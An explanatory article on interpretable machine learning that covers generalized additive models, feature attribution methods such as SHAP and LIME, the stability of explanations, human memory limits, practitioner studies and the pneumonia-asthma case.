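# Simplicity in interpretable models: adding up a few features, and the stability of explanations under small input changes

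## What an additive model is and what counts as an explanation

Interpretable machine learning is a field of statistics and computer science that studies predictive models whose workings a person can follow. The data typically come in a table. A bank has a row of measurements for each loan applicant, a hospital has one for each patient, and a model turns the row into a prediction. Each measurement is a *feature*. Someone whose loan or treatment depends on the prediction may reasonably want to know which features led to it and how much each one mattered. An additive model provides that breakdown because it computes the prediction by adding up a separate amount for each feature. Deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees do not provide one, and during the 2010s researchers developed tools that estimate a breakdown for such models after training.

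### From linear regression to the GAM

Linear regression is the simplest additive model. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds the products to a constant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can understand such a model: the features are things somebody measured, each coefficient shows the direction and size of one feature's effect, and the effects add up without mixing.

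The price is that every effect has to be a straight line. A tenth missed payment must count exactly as much as the first, and an extra thousand in income must matter as much to a rich applicant as to a poor one. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, dropped this restriction. They replaced each product with a smooth curve whose form comes from the data:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

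Here d is the number of features, b is a constant, and each f is a function of a single feature. A model of this form is a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) calls each f a *shape function*, a term machine-learning researchers still use. Linear regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

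When there are many features, a method that predicts by averaging over similar past cases finds too few of them. It then has to include less similar cases, which biases its estimates. The main motive for additive models in 1986 was to avoid this problem by estimating one curve at a time. Hastie and Tibshirani mention easier interpretation of each variable's contribution as a further advantage.

When Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to 1,030 samples of concrete, strength depended almost linearly on cement content but followed complicated curves for water and age. The slope of a linear model would have misrepresented the effect of water. A curve can also mislead, because it looks equally reliable along its whole length, even where few cases support it. For this reason, *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), which fits GAMs and other readable models to genetic sequences,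 draws a histogram of the data under each curve. In one of its plots, the final rise is based on five cases.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank scores the risk that an applicant will default as follows:

score = -2 + 0.7 × missed payments - 0.02 × income in thousands + 1.2 × debt share

Debt share is the fraction of income spent on debt repayments. An example applicant has 2 missed payments, an income of 40 thousand and a debt share of 0.5. A feature's *contribution* is the amount its term adds to the score for one input. The last column of the table shows the same contributions measured relative to an invented average applicant, who has 0.5 missed payments, an income of 50 thousand and a debt share of 0.3.

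| | Value | Contribution | Contribution relative to the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | -2.00 | -2.29 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +1.40 | +1.05 |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | -0.80 | +0.20 |
| Debt share | 0.5 | +0.60 | +0.24 |
| Score | | -0.80 | -0.80 |

The score of -0.8 is a *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), where p is the probability of default. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.45, or 45 defaults for every 100 loans repaid, which is a probability of about 0.31. The fixed function that relates the summed score to the output, here the conversion between log-odds and probability, is the *link function*, and the word "generalized" in GAM refers to it. Hastie and Tibshirani explain that the link is useful because a plain sum of curves can easily fall below 0 or rise above 1, which a probability cannot do, whereas a log-odds can take any value.

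Contributions add up only on the log-odds scale, so a reader who thinks of them in percentage points will misread the model. An increase of 0.7 in log-odds about doubles any applicant's odds of default, but its effect on the probability depends on the applicant's starting score. A third missed payment would move this applicant's probability of default from 0.31 to about 0.48, while one more missed payment would move an applicant with a score of -4 from about 0.02 to 0.04.

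Income's contribution changes sign between the two columns. An income of 40 thousand lowers the applicant's risk score by 0.8 compared with no income, but raises it by 0.2 compared with the average applicant's 50 thousand. Both figures are correct, and the model and its prediction are the same, because moving a fixed amount from a shape function into the constant doesn't change the sum. Hastie and Tibshirani fix this amount by requiring each shape function to average zero over the data. Some convention of this kind is needed for "income counted in your favour" to have a meaning.

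### Interaction and sparsity

A GAM cannot express an *interaction*, which is an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. Suppose missed payments are more alarming in people who carry a lot of debt, and the bank adds the term 0.5 × missed payments × debt share. One more missed payment now adds 0.7 to the score of an applicant with no debt and 1.2 to the score of an applicant whose whole income goes on repayments. For the applicant in the table, the new term is worth 0.5, and no fact determines how to divide it between the missed payments and the debt.

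Interactions in real data can be large. Saveliev and colleagues studied which exons a certain protein silences. Exons are segments of a gene that a cell can keep or skip. Within one subgroup, the protein silenced 94% of the exons with a particular base at a particular position, compared with 48% of those with any other base there. Across all exons, the same base hardly separated the silenced exons from the rest, so a curve for that base alone would have made it look nearly irrelevant.

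The compromise in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) is to add a small number of terms to a GAM, each depending on a chosen pair of features. A heat map can display each of these terms, so a person can still inspect every part of the model, though each term's contribution belongs to the pair and not to either feature alone.

A *sparse* model uses only a few of the available features. A common way to fit such a model is the lasso, which penalizes the size of the coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly zero. A model can be additive without being sparse, like a GAM with 500 curves, or sparse without being additive, like a formula that multiplies two features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can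 be expected to understand the prediction, even if every weight can be inspected.

### Explanations inside the model and explanations made afterwards

People use the terms in this field loosely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose distinguishing three of them. *Interpretability* is a property of a model, namely how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. *Explanation* is a broad category that includes rules, similar past cases and counterfactuals ("the bank would have approved the loan at an income of 55 thousand"). *Attribution* is the narrow task of dividing a single prediction among the features, usually with one number per feature.

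All of these concern the model. The coefficient of -0.02 shows how the bank's formula uses income. The formula may be a poor guide to whether a pay rise would make this applicant more likely to repay, which is a causal question about the applicant.

An additive model's list of contributions is already an exact attribution, because the model computes its score by summing that list. This is what people mean when they call a model its own explanation. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes the usual arrangement as a second model built to explain the first, and observes that the explanation cannot be perfectly accurate, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Such explanations lack full *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation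 matches what the model actually computes. An explanation can reproduce the model's outputs without being faithful. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data, and an "explanation" based on race reproduces the predictions fairly well although the model never uses race.

Three post-hoc methods come up constantly in this literature.

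*Gradient attributions* use the derivative of the model's score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score moves when that feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this derivative for every pixel of an image and displayed the sizes as a picture called a saliency map. They started from a linear model, whose coefficients show directly which pixels matter, and justified applying the same idea to a complex model by arguing that it is approximately linear close to any one image.

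*LIME*, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text. It runs the complex model on the copies and fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced *SHAP*, which explains a prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

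Lundberg and Lee also noticed that LIME and several other methods, including their own, produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. These methods give an additive description of a model that need not be additive.

All three methods describe the original loan score correctly. The gradient is 0.7, -0.02 and 1.2 for every applicant. LIME recovers the same coefficients if it works on the raw feature values and may keep all three, because the score is itself linear. SHAP, with the features treated as independent, gives the last column of the table. Its values differ because they measure how far this applicant is from the average, while the gradient and LIME measure how fast the score would change. Because an additive model's own breakdown is exact, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf,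 Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) uses the feature importances of such a model, trained on a national health survey, as an answer key for grading SHAP and LIME.

The interaction term makes the model harder to explain. Relative to an applicant with no missed payments and no debt, missed payments add 1.4 to the score if SHAP reveals them before the debt share and 1.9 if it reveals them after. SHAP reports the average, 1.65, which splits the 0.5 difference evenly between the two features. This is a sensible convention, but the split isn't part of the model. The gradient for missed payments is also no longer constant. It is now 0.7 plus half the debt share, so the explanation for missed payments changes when the debt share changes.

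### Two demands

Preferring simple models means wanting each prediction to be the sum of a few terms, each depending on one feature, so that a person can read each feature's contribution on its own.

The other demand is *stability*. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, put it as the requirement that "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations". If two applicants differ by a few pounds of income and receive almost the same score, it would be odd to tell one that missed payments decided the matter and the other that debt did. Researchers measure this, roughly, by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the input. (Statisticians also speak of stability when a model survives refitting on different data, which is a separate issue.)

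A model can be simple without having stable explanations, and vice versa. A linear model with 5,000 features has the same coefficients everywhere, so its gradient explanation never changes, but that explanation is too long for anyone to understand. Many current GAMs use step functions as their shape functions. If the income curve in a three-feature GAM of this kind drops by 1.0 at 40 thousand, applicants earning 39.9 and 40.1 thousand get income contributions that differ by 1.0 in log-odds. The explanation is short and exactly faithful to the model, but it changes abruptly because the model's output does.

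Still, the demands are related. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks keep the form of a linear model but let the coefficients vary from input to input, with a neural network computing them. They therefore have to require separately that the terms combine additively, that there are few of them, and that the coefficients change slowly between neighbouring inputs. They point out that without a constraint like the last one, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, even though every prediction still comes with a list of coefficients.

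## The argument that simplicity makes relevance readable

An applicant the bank turns down will want to know how much each fact about them counted. The argument that a small additive model can answer this has four premises. The first three are Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's reasons for calling linear regression interpretable: the features are meaningful, each term has a sign and a size, and adding the terms keeps their effects separate. The fourth is that there are few enough terms for a person to take in. If all four hold, anyone who reads the list of terms can see how relevant each feature was, whether the model is a linear regression or a GAM.

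### Understanding the parts and working through the whole

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that people can mean different things when they call a model transparent. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if every input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Lipton also discusses algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for example whether fitting always converges to the same solution. Researchers still use these categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, counts shape functions among the parts that a person should be able to analyse independently, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

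Additivity mainly helps with decomposability, and having few features mainly helps with simulatability. A person could explain any one curve in a GAM with 500 features but would not work through all 500 by hand.

Lipton observes that a decision tree can be very large while the path from its root to any one prediction stays short. A tree with a thousand nodes may need only ten comparisons for a given patient, whereas an additive model with a thousand terms needs all of them for every patient. Sparsity therefore matters more for additive models than for trees, at least when someone wants to check predictions by hand.

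Understanding a feature's relevance involves understanding its contribution both on its own and relative to the others. A contribution of +0.6 makes sense without the rest of the model, but whether it is large depends on the other contributions.

### What additivity guarantees

Suppose feature j changes from a to a′ in an additive model and the other features stay the same. Every other term cancels, and the score changes by

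fj(a′) - fj(a)

The other features don't appear in this expression, so the effect is the same whatever their values are. Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it with a reference value. The score then changes by exactly the feature's contribution measured from that reference. In the loan example, changing missed payments from two to zero lowers the log-odds by 1.4 whether the applicant is rich or poor. Removing two features changes the score by the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

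The Shapley value also becomes simple. SHAP needs some way to fill in the features it has not yet revealed. One common choice is to average over their marginal distribution, meaning the values they take across the whole dataset, regardless of the features already revealed. If S is the set of revealed features, the expected score of an additive model is

v(S) = b + (sum of fj(xj) for j in S) + (sum of E[fj(Xj)] for j not in S)

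Revealing feature j replaces its average term with its actual term. This changes the expected score by the same amount whichever features came before, so averaging over all the orders makes no difference:

Shapley value of feature j = fj(xj) - E[fj(Xj)]

This is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. For a linear term, it equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which gives the +1.05 for missed payments in the loan table. Lundberg and Lee had derived the linear formula for independent features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that SHAP with marginal averages recovers the terms of any GAM, even if the features depend on each other. Using standard software, they also fitted a GAM to travel data and ran a common SHAP approximation on it. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP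 values fell almost exactly on the GAM's step-shaped curve.

The result depends on the kind of average. Some versions of SHAP fill in the missing features with values that are typical given the revealed ones. Suppose a model uses only income, and the data contain a second column that is an exact copy of income. Revealing either column also determines the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, the copy receives half the credit even though the model never uses it.

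### When features multiply

Two models each give a score of 6 to the input x1 = 2, x2 = 3. One computes 1.5x1 + x2 and the other x1 × x2. Removing a feature here means setting it to 0.

| | 1.5x1 + x2 | x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 6 |
| Loss from removing x1 | 3 | 6 |
| Loss from removing x2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gain from x1 if it comes first | 3 | 0 |
| Gain from x1 if it comes second | 3 | 6 |
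| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

In the multiplying model, removing either feature reduces the score from 6 to 0, so the two losses add up to 12, twice the score. If both features start at 0 and are added one at a time, the second gets all the credit. "How much of the score was due to x1?" has no single answer, because 6, 0 and 3 are each correct for some precise version of the question.

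The Shapley value of 3 is the average of 0 and 6. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, in general, a feature's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of every two-way interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. The Shapley values in the table are the same for both models, although setting x1 to 0 leaves half the score in one and nothing in the other. Bordt and von Luxburg note that nobody can tell from the Shapley values of a single prediction whether the model has separate effects or complicated interactions. A feature can even have a value of zero because it takes part in several interactions that cancel out.

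x1 × x2 is still easy to understand, since anyone who can multiply can simulate it. Bordt and von Luxburg give a more realistic example, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case according to the most similar past cases. Writing it as a sum of terms requires interactions among many features at once, but a person can follow a prediction by looking at the few past cases that produced it. Additivity is necessary for giving each feature its own share of a prediction, but someone who would be satisfied with "these five past borrowers looked like you, and four of them defaulted" doesn't need it.

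### Why the terms should be few

Researchers who build sparse models often appeal to the limits of human memory. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, write that people can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, though they also mention the concern that a model with too few terms oversimplifies the problem. The number comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Miller noticed limits of about seven in different experiments, including how many digits people can repeat back and how many categories they can tell apart. He was less confident in the number than many who cite the paper, and suspected that its recurrence was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

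Later estimates are mostly lower. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of data and put the limit at three to five chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. Psychologists still disagree about the limit. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a task from each side of the dispute. In one, people saw an array of coloured squares and then judged whether one had changed colour. In the other, they learned a separate key press for each of nine visual features and then responded to figures that combined several of them. When the squares were shown only briefly, the estimates from the two tasks differed by one unit on average. Morra and colleagues argue that both tasks measure the same capacity, and that people use one unit of it to carry out the procedure in the squares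 task.

Reading a model is very different from these memory tests, which take the material away. Someone reading a loan explanation has the list in front of them and can go back to it. I expect the limit to matter more when people have to consider several features together. Halford and colleagues (2005) provide direct evidence on this in *How many variables can humans process?* They asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, a task chosen because it is hard to break into smaller steps. People became slower and less accurate when the interactions went from three variables to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

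A person can work through an additive model one term at a time. So the experiment supports limiting how many features interact, but gives much less reason to object to ten separate terms.

A reader could still misremember a long list of contributions after looking away from it. In Oberauer (2019), *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, people who studied longer lists of words made more mistakes, mostly by giving a different word from the same list and rarely by giving one that was not on it. Oberauer concludes that the limit on working memory is a limit on remembering which item goes with what. A list of contributions pairs features with numbers, so a reader might remember that income and debt were both on it but mix up which one counted for more.

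#### Measuring complexity by entropy

Counting terms treats a contribution of 0.001 the same as a contribution of 3. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure how widely an explanation spreads its total across the features. They ignore the signs, turn each attribution into a share of the total, and compute the entropy of the shares:

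pi = |attribution of feature i| / (sum of the absolute values of all attributions)

complexity = -(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + ... + pd ln pd)

The attribution (-1, 0) has shares of 1 and 0, so its complexity is 0, the lowest possible. The attribution (-0.5, 0.5) has two shares of one half, so its complexity is ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues use these numbers to show that combining explanations can be a problem, because averaging two with the lowest complexity, (-1, 0) and (0, 1), produces one with the highest, (-0.5, 0.5).

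The measure depends on the reference point, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. In the loan example, the three contributions have a complexity of 0.81 when measured relative to the average applicant, but 1.03 when measured from zero, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal contributions. The measure can also rate an explanation with many features as "simpler" than one with three. If one feature has 90% of the total and a thousand others share the remaining 10% equally, the complexity is about 1.02, lower than for three equal contributions. This is reasonable if the reader only wants the main factor, but it doesn't help somebody who has to check the whole calculation.

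### Obscure features and small terms

The argument fails at its first premise if the features mean nothing to the reader. "Feature 17 added 0.4" is exact, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what feature 17 is. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. The linear model may then have a simpler formula but less familiar inputs than the network. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that the comparison depends on which notion of interpretability is used.

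Raw data aren't always meaningful either. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes a small decision tree trained to recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixel values. The tree got half of them right, much better than a tree of the same size that used features a person would recognize, such as the number of corners. But nobody could see why it split on those pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar point about medical images. They suggest building explanations from the properties doctors look at, such as how irregular or elongated a piece of tissue is.

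Readers can easily misread the term for even a familiar feature. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A positive coefficient might only mean that vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. A reader could correctly understand how the formula uses vaccination and still draw a dangerous conclusion from it.

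Having many terms causes a different problem. Suppose a credit model has 500 features, and for one applicant missed payments add 0.5 to the score while each of the other 499 features adds 0.01. The missed-payments term is fifty times as large as any other, but the total is 5.49, so the top five features account for only about a tenth of it. The entropy measure does reflect this, at 5.95 out of a possible 6.21. The model is still additive and the full list of contributions is still exact, but no small group of features accounts for most of the score. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a sufficiently large linear model.

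### Additive explanations of models that are not additive

LIME and SHAP produce a list of contributions for any model, so a reader may assume that the contributions behave as they would in an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show how badly this can go. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy travelling in second class it predicted a 96% chance of survival. They then revealed his features one at a time, in two different orders:

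| | Class before age | Age before class |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | -19 points | -19 points |
| Travelling in second class | -7 points | +48 points |
| Being two years old | +81 points | +27 points |

Second class counts against the boy in one column and strongly in his favour in the other. Age and class together add about 75 percentage points in both columns, so only the division between them changes. SHAP averages over such orders and reports one positive number for class, which does not show that the sign changed.

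To find out how common this is, Gosiewska and Biecek trained four models on each of 28 public datasets: a random forest and three boosted models, which add up many small trees. They limited the trees to a depth of one in the first boosted model, two in the second and three in the third. A tree of depth one uses a single feature, so the first boosted model is additive. For 50 cases per model, 5,600 in total, they used a method that compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects and reports an interaction if the difference is large enough.

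They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. The counts in their own tables give a much lower figure, 2,036 out of 5,600, or 36%. It rises with the complexity of the model:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 (additive) | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The 15% in the first row suggests that the method can report false interactions, since an additive model has none. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data. The link function is another possible cause, because a model that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability. In either case, some of the interactions in the other rows may also be false. The results also vary greatly between datasets. On one artificial problem, every explanation of the three non-additive models contained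 an interaction, and on another none did. An overall percentage is therefore of little use to someone working with a particular dataset, who needs a way to check that dataset.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, propose such a check. They first prove that SHAP can reliably distinguish between possible models only if none of those models contains interactions. From this they derive a practical test, which is to train a GAM on the same data. If it easily matches the complex model's accuracy, or easily reproduces its predictions, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy there. If it can't, SHAP is probably leaving out something important. They compared neural networks with GAMs on three tasks:

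| Task | Neural network | GAM without interactions | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes (error, lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species from terrain (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bikes, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, which a sum of separate curves cannot express. For the photographs, the units are image patches, and even a GAM with terms that combine nine neighbouring patches performs far worse than the network. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies what the network does with images, though they acknowledge that a better GAM might narrow the gap.

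Failing the test is more informative than passing it, especially if the test only compares accuracy, because two models can be equally accurate and work very differently. Bordt and von Luxburg found that nearest-neighbour classifiers tended to be less accurate than GAMs while relying heavily on interactions. A GAM would easily match such a classifier's accuracy, but SHAP would still hide most of how the classifier works. A better test is whether the GAM reproduces the model's individual predictions, because this concerns the model itself and not just the data. When features are correlated, even passing this test doesn't guarantee that SHAP will show how the model works. Enouen and Liu prove that the version of SHAP that takes correlations into account can blur the effects of a model that is itself a GAM.

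Passing the test also makes SHAP less necessary, since a GAM can then perform the same task and be explained exactly by its own terms. Enouen and Liu draw this conclusion from the bike data, where they think training the GAM makes more sense than explaining the network.

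## What practitioners say and do: interviews, surveys and cases

Practitioners also want readable models for reasons largely unrelated to exact explanations, such as getting the legal department to approve a model.

### Interviews with people who build models

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people from 20 companies, lasting 52 minutes on average. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the others were software engineers, product managers and a user-experience researcher. They worked in banking, healthcare, social media and several other industries, on tasks such as assessing credit, predicting deaths in hospital and detecting faults in oil pumps.

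Many of the practitioners used interpretability for debugging. They didn't trust overall accuracy figures alone, so they looked at cases where they or a domain expert knew what the model ought to do. They also checked which features drove the predictions. One consultant found that the most important features were usually banal, and that new ones the client might be able to influence appeared only at the fifth or sixth. A model limited to four features would have left those out.

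Interviewees also had to explain predictions to other people. Staff at one bank needed to justify loan refusals to customers, and wanted to know what would turn a refusal into an approval. A data scientist in healthcare found that a list of the top ten features didn't help doctors, who wanted to see the five things they always look at. The doctors cared about what they could act on, which a ranking by size of contribution doesn't show.

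Almost every interviewee mentioned trust, and many said persuading colleagues to trust a model often came before anything else. One data scientist in finance supplied plots to the legal and compliance teams over a long period, and the trust this earned gave his team more freedom to choose which kinds of models to use. Interpretability in this case led to fewer restrictions on models, which is almost the opposite of a reason to keep them simple. A few interviewees thought merely including explanations reassured people, because it looked like "due diligence".

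Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances, and invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate a model's results. A sample like this can show what reasons people have, but not how common each reason is or whether acting on it leads to better decisions. Most of the interviewees built models, so the accounts of what doctors and loan officers need are largely second-hand. Being uneasy about black boxes didn't stop people from using them, and most of the interviewees wanted better tools for understanding neural networks.

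They were also uneasy about the existing tools. One described LIME as "highly volatile" because its results changed a lot with the random seed and the choice of features. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he wasn't sure this was good enough. Because its results depend on the seed, LIME can give different explanations of the same input, which is a more basic problem than giving different explanations of similar inputs.

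Customers may never see most of these explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that restates much of Rudin's position, cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and others that found organizations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

### Data scientists reading GAMs and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether 11 data scientists at a large technology company could read model explanations correctly. They planted some common data problems in US census data from 1994, which the models used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six participants worked with an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), a GAM from the software package InterpretML that builds each shape function from many small decision trees. The other five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model that was about equally accurate.

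Kaur and colleagues then asked questions that touched on six problems. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
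| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

An experienced data scientist could get the first two right without looking at a plot. The others required noticing something odd in the data or the plots, and at most four people noticed any one of them. The replaced ages produced a large spike at 38 in the plots. One GAM user commented on it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation was faithful and the participant read it correctly, but they took the spike as a fact about income when it was a sign of bad data.

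In a follow-up survey, Kaur and colleagues asked 197 people with machine-learning experience about the same models, showing them either GAM or SHAP plots. For about half, they had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The GAM users read the plots more accurately than the SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood them, and found the task less demanding. People who saw scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using the GAM, but few said anything looked suspicious. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, though those with more machine-learning experience were more reluctant to do so.

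Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score axis in the explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the plot of a single feature. About half didn't understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for predictions or true labels. Readers who can see that one bar is longer than another may therefore still not know what the bars measure.

The advantage of GAMs in this study may partly come from clearer plots, since the two software packages draw them differently. Three of the study's authors also helped to develop InterpretML, although the team registered its main comparisons before analysing the data. The over-trust is less likely to be a quirk of these two packages. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several studies, with both practitioners and lay users, have found people misusing and over-trusting interpretability tools. (Controlled experiments on whether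 simple models help people come later.)

### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument from practice for additive models concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

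A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would be withholding the treatment that had made the risk low.

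The project's researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project therefore used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the researchers could find and change.

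Twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitted a GAM to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. They describe two repairs: deleting the term, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because every term averages zero, deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model would be riskier, because the curves of correlated features could change to make up for the missing column.

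They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, and suspected the same cause. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had learned no rule about it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's summary of a 2017 talk. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset had no values in that range. Someone had apparently recorded all normal heart rates as 0, the value for 91% of the patients.

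The study compared AUCs on pneumonia and on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models did at least as well as the complex ones on pneumonia and about as well on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. The GAM with pair terms beat logistic regression by 0.014, so the network may have been slightly better.

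No one could have found the asthma problem from any of these figures, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the measured AUC slightly while making the model safer to use.

The readmission model is additive but has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues explain individual predictions by sorting the terms by how much they add to that patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the numbers of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 months and in the last 3 months. A doctor would probably treat these overlapping counts as a single reason.

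People often retell the pneumonia case as a success in practice, but the 2015 paper doesn't report deploying the GAM or comparing how patients fared. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, correctly writes that the asthma association could be removed before deployment because the model was editable. The asthma example is also weaker evidence about detection than it seems, since Caruana and colleagues already knew about the association when they looked at the curves. Chest pain and lung disease are better examples, because they came to suspect those terms from the curves. A single case cannot show how often a reader would catch such a term. In Kaur and colleagues' study, most participants missed the spike at age 38.

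*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a test of GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of a GAM. Seven data scientists used it to look for surprising patterns in a loan-default model and edit its curves. All seven had built GAMs at work, and three used them several times a week. Some professionals therefore use GAMs regularly, but we can't estimate how many from this sample because the participants had answered an advertisement on the website of a GAM software library.

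### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending has routinely used additive models for longer than any other field. A credit scorecard is a GAM with step-shaped curves. It gives an applicant points for each feature, depending on the range the value falls into, and adds them up.

In the United States, lenders have a legal reason to want a score broken down by feature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender who refuses an application to disclose the reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that these notices make lending more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination.

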